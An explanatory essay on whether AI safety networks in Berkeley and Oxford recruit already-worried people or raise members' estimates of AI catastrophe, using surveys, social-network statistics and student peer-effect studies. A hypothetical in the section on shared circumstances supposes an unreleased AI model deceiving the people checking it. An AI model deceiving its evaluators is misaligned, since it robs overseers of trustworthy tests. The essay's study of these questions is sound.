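# Do concerned people join AI safety networks, or do the networks make people concerned?

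## The networks, the estimates and the possible explanations

Many people who work on artificial intelligence think there is some chance that it will destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its own future. They disagree widely about how large that chance is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts it at 99%. High estimates are common in a few connected networks, whose main centres are the San Francisco Bay Area (especially Berkeley) and Oxford in England.

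Two of these networks overlap heavily. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a website about reasoning well, and has its largest centre in Berkeley. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. It began in Oxford with a focus on global poverty, and many of its members now prioritise AI risk. Many AI safety specialists have come from each network. These are people who work mainly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, as distinct from AI researchers in general. People who already feared AI may have sought out these networks, or the networks may have made their members afraid. Two less obvious possibilities involve who leaves and what members know.

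### What a risk estimate measures

A risk estimate, which insiders usually call p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. It is a personal judgement, since nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds. People also disagree about what "doom" covers, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

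One person's estimate of AI risk can differ greatly depending on whether the question is about losing control or about everyone dying. In a comment on the 2026 post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the Berkeley safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Shlegeris also mostly agreed with an analysis by a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a one in four chance of leading to literal human extinction within 300 years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction by this route. Some survey respondents drew a similar distinction. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future need not be bad.

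Time limits matter at least as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest estimate is 125 times the lowest, though all came from the same panel in the same few weeks. A p(doom) of 10% is therefore hard to interpret without a date and an assumed rate of progress, and comparing two people's figures without these details is even harder.

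### Berkeley and Oxford

The oldest organisation in either place is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. By MIRI's own account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such a system with human values would be a real problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. Neither LessWrong nor effective altruism existed yet, so membership of them could not have changed his mind. MIRI now holds that extinction is the default outcome of building superintelligence, and it wants AI development to stop.

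The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 as a small group at Oxford University to study humanity's long-run prospects. One of his first hires was Anders Sandberg. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), both men already belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people enthusiastic about radically improving human biology and lifespans.

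The link between Oxford and Berkeley is almost as old as the institute. In November 2006 the institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy department, helped to start a group blog called Overcoming Bias, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). The blog's main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded that site, now at the centre of Berkeley's rationalist community, and used those blog posts as its first content. He had also spoken at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

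At first, FHI focused less on AI than on the ethics of human enhancement. That changed when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke there, and attendees received an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller.

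Effective altruism took shape in the same city over the same years. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) *About CEA*, Giving What We Can began in 2009 and CEA itself in 2011. Members of Giving What We Can pledge a share of their income to charity, and CEA's founders came up with the movement's name. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, was also a senior researcher at FHI. CEA and FHI set up a joint project in 2014. CEA started its EA Global conferences in 2015 and opened a permanent office in Berkeley in 2017, in addition to the one in Oxford.

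People have moved between these organisations ever since. Jan Leike worked at FHI for a time, then led alignment work at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, both in San Francisco. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent organisation GovAI. One of GovAI's research fellows, Alan Chan, is listed as one of Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* in Berkeley. Katja Grace and colleagues at FHI began the project that became AI Impacts, which MIRI also helped fund. AI Impacts later ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers, so people in the networks also produced the standard measure of what other researchers think.

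Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its last home, Trajan House, is still a meeting place. FHI and CEA shared this Oxford office building from 2021, and CEA has run it since August 2025. People from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and from several grant-makers also work there. In *Trajan House current goals and updates*, the building's manager describes the daily lunch as an important point of impromptu contact between projects.

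Berkeley has two counterparts. Constellation is a research centre with fellowships, talks and office space. More than 100 people from dozens of AI safety organisations use it each week, according to *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*. Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and training programmes, opened in 2023. It is owned by the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events at the campus in a year.

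Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its funds come mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it by far the biggest funder in the field. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020. Its records also show two grants, totalling $776,271, towards the shared Oxford office.

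Still, the networks are not a single bloc. When CEA polled the guests of a small 2026 summit for leaders in the field, one commenter objected that the organisers had selected people who shared "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views (the last two are office buildings). The organisers conceded that this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter listed groups that the label leaves out, including people close to MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic staff.

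### The pattern to be explained

The guests at that summit gave a median of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". AI researchers in general gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors, which asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment and set no time limit. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Their figure is lower partly because it covers extinction alone. Wording does not explain the gap between 25% and 5%, because those two questions are similar and the lack of a deadline should have raised the researchers' answers. However, the two surveys were more than two years apart, and AI progressed fast in that time.

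These numbers show degrees of worry, since a researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction is worried by any ordinary standard. Some concern about AI is widespread among people who follow it, and it shows clearly in forecasts of lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster was the most pessimistic at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the general public.

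High estimates of the chance of permanent catastrophe, say 25% or more, cluster in Berkeley and Oxford. The threshold is a convention. But explaining why someone takes AI risk seriously at all doesn't explain why they put the probability that high. Taking the risk seriously requires a reason to think the danger is possible, while a high estimate requires a reason to think that most, or at least many, of the ways to avoid it will fail. Far fewer people outside the networks accept a reason of the second kind.

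### Four explanations

Selection means that people who already hold a view are more likely to join a group, or to be admitted to it. For example, a student who has believed since school that machines will outgrow human control might discover LessWrong, recognise the argument and apply for a fellowship in Berkeley, without anyone having changed their mind. Admission matters because much of the network chooses who takes part. Fellowships choose among applicants, grant-makers choose among proposals and summits send invitations. Even if a group's applicants held a wide range of views, the group could still end up with high estimates if the people choosing preferred candidates who see the problem as they do.

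Selection also happens when people leave. Suppose a researcher joins with an estimate of 20%, lowers it to 2% after a year of reading, and leaves to work on malaria. The group's average then rises because it no longer includes that researcher, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Some people leave for other reasons. Many of FHI's researchers left because the university would not let the institute hire, so their departures are not evidence of what they thought about AI.

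Under the shared-circumstances explanation, members hold similar views because they have the same information, jobs or incentives, and they would hold those views even if they never spoke to each other. For example, a tester at an AI company sees an unreleased model deceive the people checking it and raises her estimate of the risk, as a tester at a rival company might after seeing the same thing. In this case, the insiders know more than outsiders. A less flattering possibility is that someone whose salary comes from grants to prevent an AI catastrophe has an incentive not to rule one out. That incentive affects each employee separately.

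The remaining explanation is influence, in which membership itself changes a person's view. For example, a graduate might join effective altruism to fight poverty, thinking AI risk is science fiction, then spend two years in an office where most colleagues put the risk at 30% and come to put it at 20%. The movement as a whole shifted similarly, from poverty towards the long-run future. So did Ord, who founded a charity for effective giving and later published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020. However, a movement can also shift because new people arrive, and a person's cause priority (what they think most deserves work) can change while their risk estimate stays the same.

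Influence can come from arguments as well as social pressure, so the word is not a criticism. The graduate may have met a new argument, looked for a flaw and found none. People who move to a cancer institute presumably learn about cancer in a similar way, and nobody calls that groupthink. Or the graduate may have noticed that people at lunch responded to low estimates with awkward silence. Both count as influence because the graduate would not have changed their mind had they stayed away, but only the first gives an outsider a reason to adopt their view.

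Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. Few newcomers can check every step of an argument about how a future AI system would behave, so they rely partly on the judgment of clever, well-informed colleagues who accept it. Such deference can be sensible, as it is with a doctor, but not when the colleagues are deferring too, because then a roomful of people who all say 30% may include only two or three who worked it out for themselves.

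## How selection can be told apart from influence, and what depends on the answer

Measuring influence requires data on members' views before they joined and now, and on outsiders' views at the same two times. Researchers can then divide the current gap between the groups into the gap that existed before members joined and the change since then.

gap now = difference before joining + (members' change − outsiders' change)

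The difference before joining comes from selection. The part in brackets is the members' extra change, and under one assumption it measures influence.

In an invented example, the average risk estimate among members of a group was 20% before they joined and 30% two years later, while the average among outsiders rose from 5% to 8%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
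| Outsiders | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 22 points | +7 points |

Of the final 22-point gap between members and outsiders, 15 points existed before anyone joined, so that part is selection. The other 7 points are how much more members rose than outsiders afterward. Someone who looked only at members would credit the group with their whole 10-point rise, even though outsiders rose 3 points without joining.

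Education researchers know that how much students change during college can be a misleading measure of its effect. Pascarella (1991), drawing on hundreds of studies, warned that students' change between their first and final years probably overstates what college does for critical thinking and verbal skills, because people usually improve at these with age. Pascarella added that college can have an effect even where students do not change. Similarly, a group could keep its members at 20% while everyone else fell to 10%, and anyone watching only the members would conclude that the group had no effect.

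The 7 points count as influence only if members would have changed as much as outsiders did had they never joined. Nobody can observe that, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People often join a group when their views are already changing. A student who starts to worry about AI in March and applies for a fellowship in June might well have been more worried by December anyway. Even without the group, members might also have followed AI news more closely than outsiders, or had jobs that exposed them to more of it.

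The estimate of influence also depends on the scale used. Members went from 20% to 30% and outsiders from 5% to 8%, so members rose 7 points more, but both groups' odds grew by nearly the same factor, about 1.71 for members and 1.65 for outsiders. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, people who see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it points to danger should multiply their odds by the same factor. If we treat each average as one person's estimate, the outsiders' factor would have brought members to about 29% without any influence from one another. On that reading, influence accounts for less than 1 point of the members' rise, rather than 7.

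The result also depends on when a person counts as having joined. Many people read LessWrong for years before they apply for anything. If a fellowship takes its "before" measurement on the first day, it will count any influence LessWrong has already had on them as selection.

### When doubters leave

Departures alone can raise a group's average substantially. In another invented case, a group has 100 members whose estimates average 20% and never change. Over a few years, 40 members whose estimates average 8% leave. The remaining 60 average 28%, since (100 × 20 − 40 × 8) / 60 = 28. A researcher comparing the group's averages before and after would find a rise of 8 percentage points, which is more than the extra change in the earlier example.

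A researcher can correct for this by comparing people with their own earlier answers. If the researcher follows all 100, including those who left, the average stays at 20%. If the researcher follows only the 60 who stayed, it is 28% at both dates. Neither average changes, so the group is more worried at the second date only because the people who stayed were already more worried when they arrived.

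Following only the people who stay can still mislead when some members do change their minds. Suppose ten members raise their estimates of AI risk and stay, while ten others lower theirs by the same amount and leave. A study of those who stayed would show only increases, so membership would appear to make people more afraid. The same thing can happen even if nobody formally leaves, because people who lose interest in a movement tend to stop answering its questionnaires.

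### Why one survey cannot separate them

A survey that asks each person only once shows only the size of the gap. In the invented example it would find 22 points, which could be all selection, all influence or any mixture. Asking respondents about their age, training, job and friends, and estimating how much of the gap these explain, helps much less than one might expect.

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called the difficulty the reflection problem. It arises when a researcher observes people's behaviour and tries to infer whether a group's average behaviour affects its members. Because the average is made up of the members' own behaviour, they will resemble it, much as a person resembles their reflection, whether or not it affects them.

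A simple model shows why the resemblance is uninformative. Manski (1991), in a working paper of the same title, wrote each person's behaviour as the sum of a pull from the group's average and a contribution from the person's own characteristics, plus chance. Call the strength of the pull β. Averaging over everyone in the group gives

group average = β × group average + average own contribution

and therefore

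group average = average own contribution / (1 − β).

Suppose a survey finds that the group's average risk estimate is 30%. This result is consistent with different values of β. If β is 0, the members would average 30% even without influencing each other. If β is 0.5, their own characteristics account for 15%, and mutual influence doubles it to 30%.

Background questions can help a researcher measure peer influence only under narrow conditions. Manski showed that the characteristics that define the group and those that directly shape behaviour must be moderately related. If one set determines the other, or if the two are unrelated, the data cannot show how strong the influence is. The researcher must also know in advance whose behaviour could influence each person. In Manski's example of school achievement, the conclusion depends on which pupils the researcher assumes compare themselves with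 each other. The same data can fit the claim that pupils' results mirror their peers' and their own ability has no direct effect, or the claim that peers have no effect. For an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, the relevant peers might be the people in the office, the readers of LessWrong or machine learning researchers generally, and a survey of risk estimates cannot settle which.

Manski thought this explained why economists and sociologists had long disagreed about social influence. Many economists regarded it as an illusion, while sociologists regarded it as fundamental. The available data on behaviour fitted both views, so neither side gave way.

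Even knowing exactly who is friends with whom is not enough to tell selection from influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey's example may have inspired him, or Joey may have infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. They may be friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because they met in a club for thrill-seekers. They may have bonded over roller coasters, which both enjoy because of a taste for thrills that also makes them jump. Or both may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses, when jumping is safer than staying.

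Most of these have counterparts among people who worry about AI. Joey's example is influence, the collapsing bridge is a shared circumstance, and the friendships based on a common taste are selection. (Network researchers call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily.) The roller-coaster case causes researchers the most trouble because the trait behind it is hidden. Ian and Joey might both be unusually willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion, and might have met at a LessWrong meetup for that reason. If Joey reads the case for AI catastrophe in January and puts the probability at 30%, and Ian does the same in June, a researcher with monthly estimates from both would see Ian's estimate follow Joey's, even if Ian never heard Joey's opinion.

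Joey's view in January is evidence about Joey's hidden trait. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's trait is evidence about Ian's, which helps to predict Ian's view in June. Joey's earlier view will therefore predict Ian's later one with or without influence. Shalizi and Thomas proved that taking account of Ian's own earlier view does not remove this problem. Assuming that all the relationships are linear does not remove it either. Repeated surveys deal with selective exit, but they are not enough to establish influence if people with a hidden trait both seek each other out and change their minds in similar ways.

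Researchers have tried to get round this problem with more data. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Sinan Aral and colleagues of how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger. Aral's team paired users who were similar on 46 characteristics but differed in whether they had a contact who used the service. No survey of AI opinion records nearly that many characteristics, but a trait outside the 46 could still have led people both to choose similar contacts and to take up the service. Another approach uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian. The same test might be applied to junior researchers and the senior people they admire. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same lopsided pattern in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody.

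Shared circumstances, like selection, can be mistaken for influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes these two sources of error using an imaginary college. Two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both were recently injured, and their weight then changes because of the injuries. This is selection on something the researcher did not record. Shared circumstances are the second source of error, because people with ties to each other also tend to share surroundings that can change them both.

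### Designs that help

Researchers can separate selection from influence by comparing network members with outsiders who resemble them even in unmeasured traits, or by arranging for people to meet by some means other than their own choice.

Measuring people's concern before they join shows how much future members already differ from those who never join. Ideally, a researcher would ask every first-year student at a university for a risk estimate, then follow both the students who get involved in effective altruism or the rationalist community and those who don't. A panel (a group of people who answer the same questions at least twice) is less useful if it starts with existing members. For instance, the panel that followed effective altruists from 2015 to 2017 could not capture changes that happened before its first round.

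Random assignment deals with hidden traits directly, because people with a taste for strange arguments are as likely to end up in one group as another. Researchers won't be able to randomise who moves to Berkeley, but they could randomly assign visiting fellows to desks or students to reading groups. Such an experiment would measure the effect of some extra contact between people who are already interested, not the effect of joining a network.

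Comparing members with rejected applicants is more practical. Both groups wanted to join, so they share much of what drew people in. The sociologist Doug McAdam made a similar comparison for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign, according to 2008 course notes on *The Biographical Consequences of Activism*. He traced 330 applicants, 212 who took part and 118 who did not turn up. Their application forms recorded their views beforehand, and on many measures the two groups had started out similar. Afterwards, the volunteers were far more politically active than those who had not turned up, and the difference persisted. Volunteers who stayed in touch with one another were the most active.

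This is good but not conclusive evidence that the summer changed people, because the no-shows chose to stay away, and whatever kept them at home may also have kept them out of politics later. Comparing participants with rejected applicants avoids this problem, but the selection committee may prefer applicants who share its views. The fairest comparison is between applicants who just got in and applicants who just missed. A fellowship in Berkeley could do this cheaply by asking all its applicants for a risk estimate when they apply and again a year later. If many of the rejected applicants found another way into the network, the comparison would understate the network's influence.

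Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. Manski concluded that any study of social influence has to rely heavily on such statements and on experiments, because patterns of behaviour are too weak as evidence on their own.

### Three groups of students

Universities are convenient places to tell selection from influence because they record who arrives and when. Studies of three universities reached quite different conclusions.

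In 1934 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb took a job at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative families, but few of their teachers were conservative. Newcomb questioned the students over several years. According to Converse's *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, their views moved steadily to the left during college, and the change was greatest among those most involved in college life and most respected by their peers.

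Conservative students who disliked Bennington could have left, which would have made the remaining students look more liberal. According to the same course notes, which also cover a 1991 book on Bennington by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, Newcomb considered this and thought it unlikely to have distorted the results. The Depression is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it made radical reform attractive to many Americans with no connection to the college. But students became more liberal as they progressed, whichever year they had entered. Family background gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. About 60% of the women with conservative parents stayed Republican, while 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. So up to 40% of the first group left their parents' politics, compared with 10% of the second, and ordinary drift away from one's parents would not obviously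 produce such a lopsided result.

Teaching can't be the whole explanation, because liberal views also spread among students of science and music, though slightly less. Status probably played a part. Liberal students were more likely to become leaders, and students counted their more liberal classmates as closer friends. But it is unclear whether admired students absorbed the local view faster or whether absorbing it made students admired.

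The effect lasted. Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960 and found their politics very stable, as much among those who had changed at college as among those who had arrived liberal. A third round followed in the 1980s, with about 400 women expected to take part, according to the grant application listed by Grantome. Someone who still holds a view decades after leaving a group may therefore have picked it up there. This means that former members of AI safety networks who remain worried about AI can't be treated as independent witnesses just because they have left.

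Economics students look like a similar case, but the evidence about them is mixed. Several experiments found them more selfish than other students, and the economist Robert Frank and colleagues argued that their training was partly to blame. But John Carter and Michael Irons concluded from a bargaining game that economists are "born, not made". And when Anthony Yezer and colleagues left envelopes of cash in classrooms, economics students returned more of them than other students did.

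Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied real donation decisions. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student whether they wanted to add a few francs to their fees for either of two funds, one offering cheap loans to needy students and the other supporting foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 people over five semesters. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for all other students.

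Much of that gap existed when new students made their first decision, before attending any classes. At that point, 68.0% of economics and business students gave, compared with 72.8% of others. In the main stage of the degree, after about two years, the figures were 56.1% and 69.9%. Comparing a snapshot of each stage would therefore suggest that the gap grew from 5 to 14 percentage points as students learned economic theory.

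Frey and Meier found that most of this growth came from further selection. An exam removed many students at the end of the first stage, and those who passed then chose between economics and business. Of those who chose business, 61% had given in the earlier stage, compared with 73% of those who chose economics, so the difference existed before they specialised. Frey and Meier then compared each student's decisions only with that same student's decisions at other times, using the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once, and found that another semester of economics had no measurable effect.

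This result makes it harder to infer influence from the fact that views grow stronger with seniority. AI safety also has a series of gates, from reading groups to fellowships to jobs, and if each gate favours people who are more worried, senior staff will have higher risk estimates than beginners even if nobody persuades anybody. However, Frey and Meier's evidence concerns small donations, and students may change their opinions without changing whether they give five francs. In one experiment they cite, André Blais and Robert Young gave Canadian students a talk of 10 to 12 minutes on a theory in which voting is hardly worth the trouble, and turnout among them fell by 7 percentage points.

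Opinions seem to respond to what people study. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) used surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges and found that, relative to the natural sciences, economics and business moved students to the right, while the humanities and social sciences moved them to the left. Economics and business students shifted on questions such as taxes and healthcare, and humanities and social science students on race and LGBTQ issues. *Political Views and College Choices in a Polarized America* (Acton, Cook and Ugalde, 2025) also found selection. In its choice experiments, political identity played a meaningful part in where students wanted to enrol.

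From 1993, Dartmouth College in New Hampshire assigned first-year students to rooms at random, shuffling their housing forms by hand within piles sorted by sex and by four habits such as smoking and keeping late hours. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) studied 1,589 of these students and found no relation between their earlier test scores and those of their roommates, as expected with random assignment. In some earlier classes, which the college had not assigned at random, roommates' maths scores were clearly related. If those roommates had gone on to get similar grades, a researcher might have mistaken selection for influence.

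Even with random assignment, roommates' first-year grades were weakly related. When a roommate's average was one grade point higher, a student's own average was about 0.12 points higher. This relation had disappeared by the final year. Random assignment doesn't rule out the effects of shared circumstances, such as a noisy building. Sacerdote checked for these by pairing each student with a random person from the same floor, and found no relation between their grades.

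Roommates had larger effects on social life. Students were about 8 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority if their first-year roommate did, even though nobody could join until the second year, when few still shared a room. When both students in a two-person room joined one, they picked the same house 27% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. But roommates had no detectable effect on what a student chose to study. Both took a humanities subject in 13% of pairs, and 12% would be expected by chance.

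Political views fall in between. Logan Strother and colleagues found that first-year college roommates had a modest but significant effect on each other's ideology, as PsyPost reported in *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (2021). Studies of younger friends also find modest influence. Jaccard, Blanton and Dodge's *Peer Influences on Risk Behavior* followed about 1,700 pairs of school friends for a year to see whether they affected each other's drinking and sexual activity. Studies that measured friends only once had suggested a moderate to strong effect, but it was small, though reliable, after allowing for selection and for events that affected both friends.

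People also leave friendships selectively. In a 1978 study summarised in the textbook chapter *Homophily*, Denise Kandel asked high-school students about their habits and best friends at the start and end of a school year. Friends who differed in marijuana use, misbehaviour or educational plans tended to end their friendships and make new friends who were more like them, though politics mattered less.

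None of these groups closely resembles the one in Berkeley. Dartmouth roommates did not choose each other, and most presumably talked about many things besides their choice of degree. AI safety networks exist because of a shared belief about AI risk, so people probably join and leave over that belief far more than Dartmouth students sort themselves by grades. Members also discuss it for years, at work and often with their closest friends, which is more like Bennington than a year of sharing a room at Dartmouth. Selection and influence could plausibly both be larger than in most of these studies, and we can't reliably apply the studies' proportions to AI safety networks.

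### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters to an outsider deciding how much weight to give the group's opinion. If 59 well-informed people say that the risk is around 25%, their answers may amount to fewer than 59 separate pieces of evidence.

If selection explains why network members agree, their agreement mostly reflects who was let in. Imagine that 1,000 people study AI separately, without meeting, and a club admits the 59 with the highest risk estimates. The members have not influenced each other, but their agreement reveals little about AI, because the club would look the same whether the other 941 thought the risk was 10% or zero. Admitting more people by the same rule would not help. The useful figure is the average of all 1,000, and calculating it requires finding the people who never joined.

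If influence explains it, the opinions are not independent. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors, meaning how much they tend to be too high or too low together. The formula is based on the accuracy of the group's average. Averaging partly cancels independent errors but not shared ones, however many people share them. The formula assumes that everyone is about equally accurate alone.

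If r = 0, 59 people count as 59. They count as about 9 if r = 0.1 and about 3 if r = 0.3. Adding more people barely helps when r is 0.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3. Nobody knows the value of r for estimates of AI risk, because calculating it would require measuring everyone's errors, and that requires knowing the right answer.

The value of r depends heavily on how much members defer to one another. If 58 of them carefully check an argument that the other one found, r may be fairly low, but if they simply trust that person, r is close to 1. Selection can also raise r. People who join because they share a hidden trait, such as a willingness to follow strange arguments, will tend to make the same mistakes when that trait misleads them.

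None of this shows that the group is mistaken. Engineers who suspect that a dam is unsafe may seek jobs at an institute for dam safety and then alarm each other further, but the dam's safety doesn't depend on how they came to worry about it. They may have joined the institute because they understood dams better than other people did, and what they learned from each other may be correct. An outsider who finds out how they came to agree has reason to give less weight to the number who agree and to examine the dam itself.

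A smaller effective number of opinions makes an estimate of risk less certain, not lower. Three independent opinions that average 25% still give an estimate of 25%, but with less certainty than 59 would. The same correction applies to sceptics, who also chose their profession and listen to their colleagues. If the errors of the 2,778 AI researchers in the 2023 survey had an average correlation of only 0.05, their answers would carry about as much information as 20 independent opinions.

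## Surveys of machine learning researchers by country, training and institution

People who publish machine learning research are the obvious comparison group for measuring how far the networks differ from everyone else. They know the technology, work all over the world, and most have no tie to either network. The main source on their views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, the Berkeley project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

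AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest wave of the survey. Its subtitle summarises what respondents expect of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 wave was larger, and its organisers published the answers by respondents' region, employer and amount of prior thought.

### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, started with the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and emailed them all, but about 1,600 messages bounced. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. A $50 reward had brought in many more replies in a pilot, so the team offered it to everyone. Of the people with a working address,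 15% (2,778) responded.

Each respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
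| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median is higher in the second row than in the first, even though extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, but two random groups of this size should roughly agree. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. A change of wording can apparently double the median, an effect about as large as a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points between two groups of researchers.

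Everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One might have expected a higher mean, since respondents were assuming that the machines would exist. Perhaps having to divide the total five ways kept people from giving very large numbers to one outcome.

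Many researchers outside the networks also give high estimates. On the fourth question, one respondent in ten gave at least 25% to an extremely bad outcome. On the question about losing control, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the respondents gave 29% or more. By comparison, at least half of the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit gave 25% or more. The networks therefore have two to five times the usual share of very worried people, depending on the question used.

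This makes selection a possible explanation. If the respondents were typical, a tenth of the roughly 18,500 researchers who received the invitation, or about 1,850 people, would have high estimates. The networks could recruit many members from that group without changing anyone's mind, though the survey can't show whether they recruited this way.

The repeated waves also give a rough idea of how much outsiders' views changed over time. Between mid-2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the medians on the two extinction questions asked in both years did not change, and the means changed by about 1 percentage point at most. On the question with five outcomes, the mean for the worst one fell from 14% to 9%, but its median was 5% in both years, as it had been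 in 2016.

Machine learning researchers in general did not give higher risk estimates after a year of startling news about AI. If network members became more worried over the same months, the news alone would not explain it, though they might have interpreted the news differently. Each wave surveyed a new sample, so these figures don't track changes in any individual's view.

The share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. But their median risk estimate did not rise, which suggests that they did not become more afraid.

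### Region, employer and prior thought

Grace and colleagues compared respondents by where they took their first degree. The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% among those who studied in Asia and 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe.

Researchers educated in America and Europe gave the lower figure, although they have presumably had more contact with effective altruists and LessWrong readers. One would expect the opposite if concern in the field had spread outwards from Berkeley and Oxford. The finding counts against the networks as the main source of moderate worry among AI researchers worldwide. It is much weaker evidence about the very high estimates within the networks, which could have a different cause.

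The place of someone's first degree is a poor guide to whom they talk to now, because people who studied in Beijing or Delhi may have spent the past ten years in California. People also like to answer in round numbers. If many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a fairly small difference between two groups can put one group's median at 5% and the other's at 10%.

Researchers who had studied in Asia also expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, they expected that milestone significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, the peer-reviewed version of the same paper). Expecting powerful AI sooner could make a person more worried, since it leaves less time to make it safe. But the whole sample's forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 without a rise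 in the median risk estimate, so earlier forecasts don't necessarily make people more worried.

Respondents in academia and in industry both had a median of 5%, so the type of employer made no visible difference. This is a weak test of the shared-circumstances explanation. A salary from an AI company could lead industry researchers to play down the danger and give lower answers than academics, while inside knowledge could alarm them and raise their answers, and the two effects could cancel out. "Industry" also covers far more than the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, where inside knowledge would matter most.

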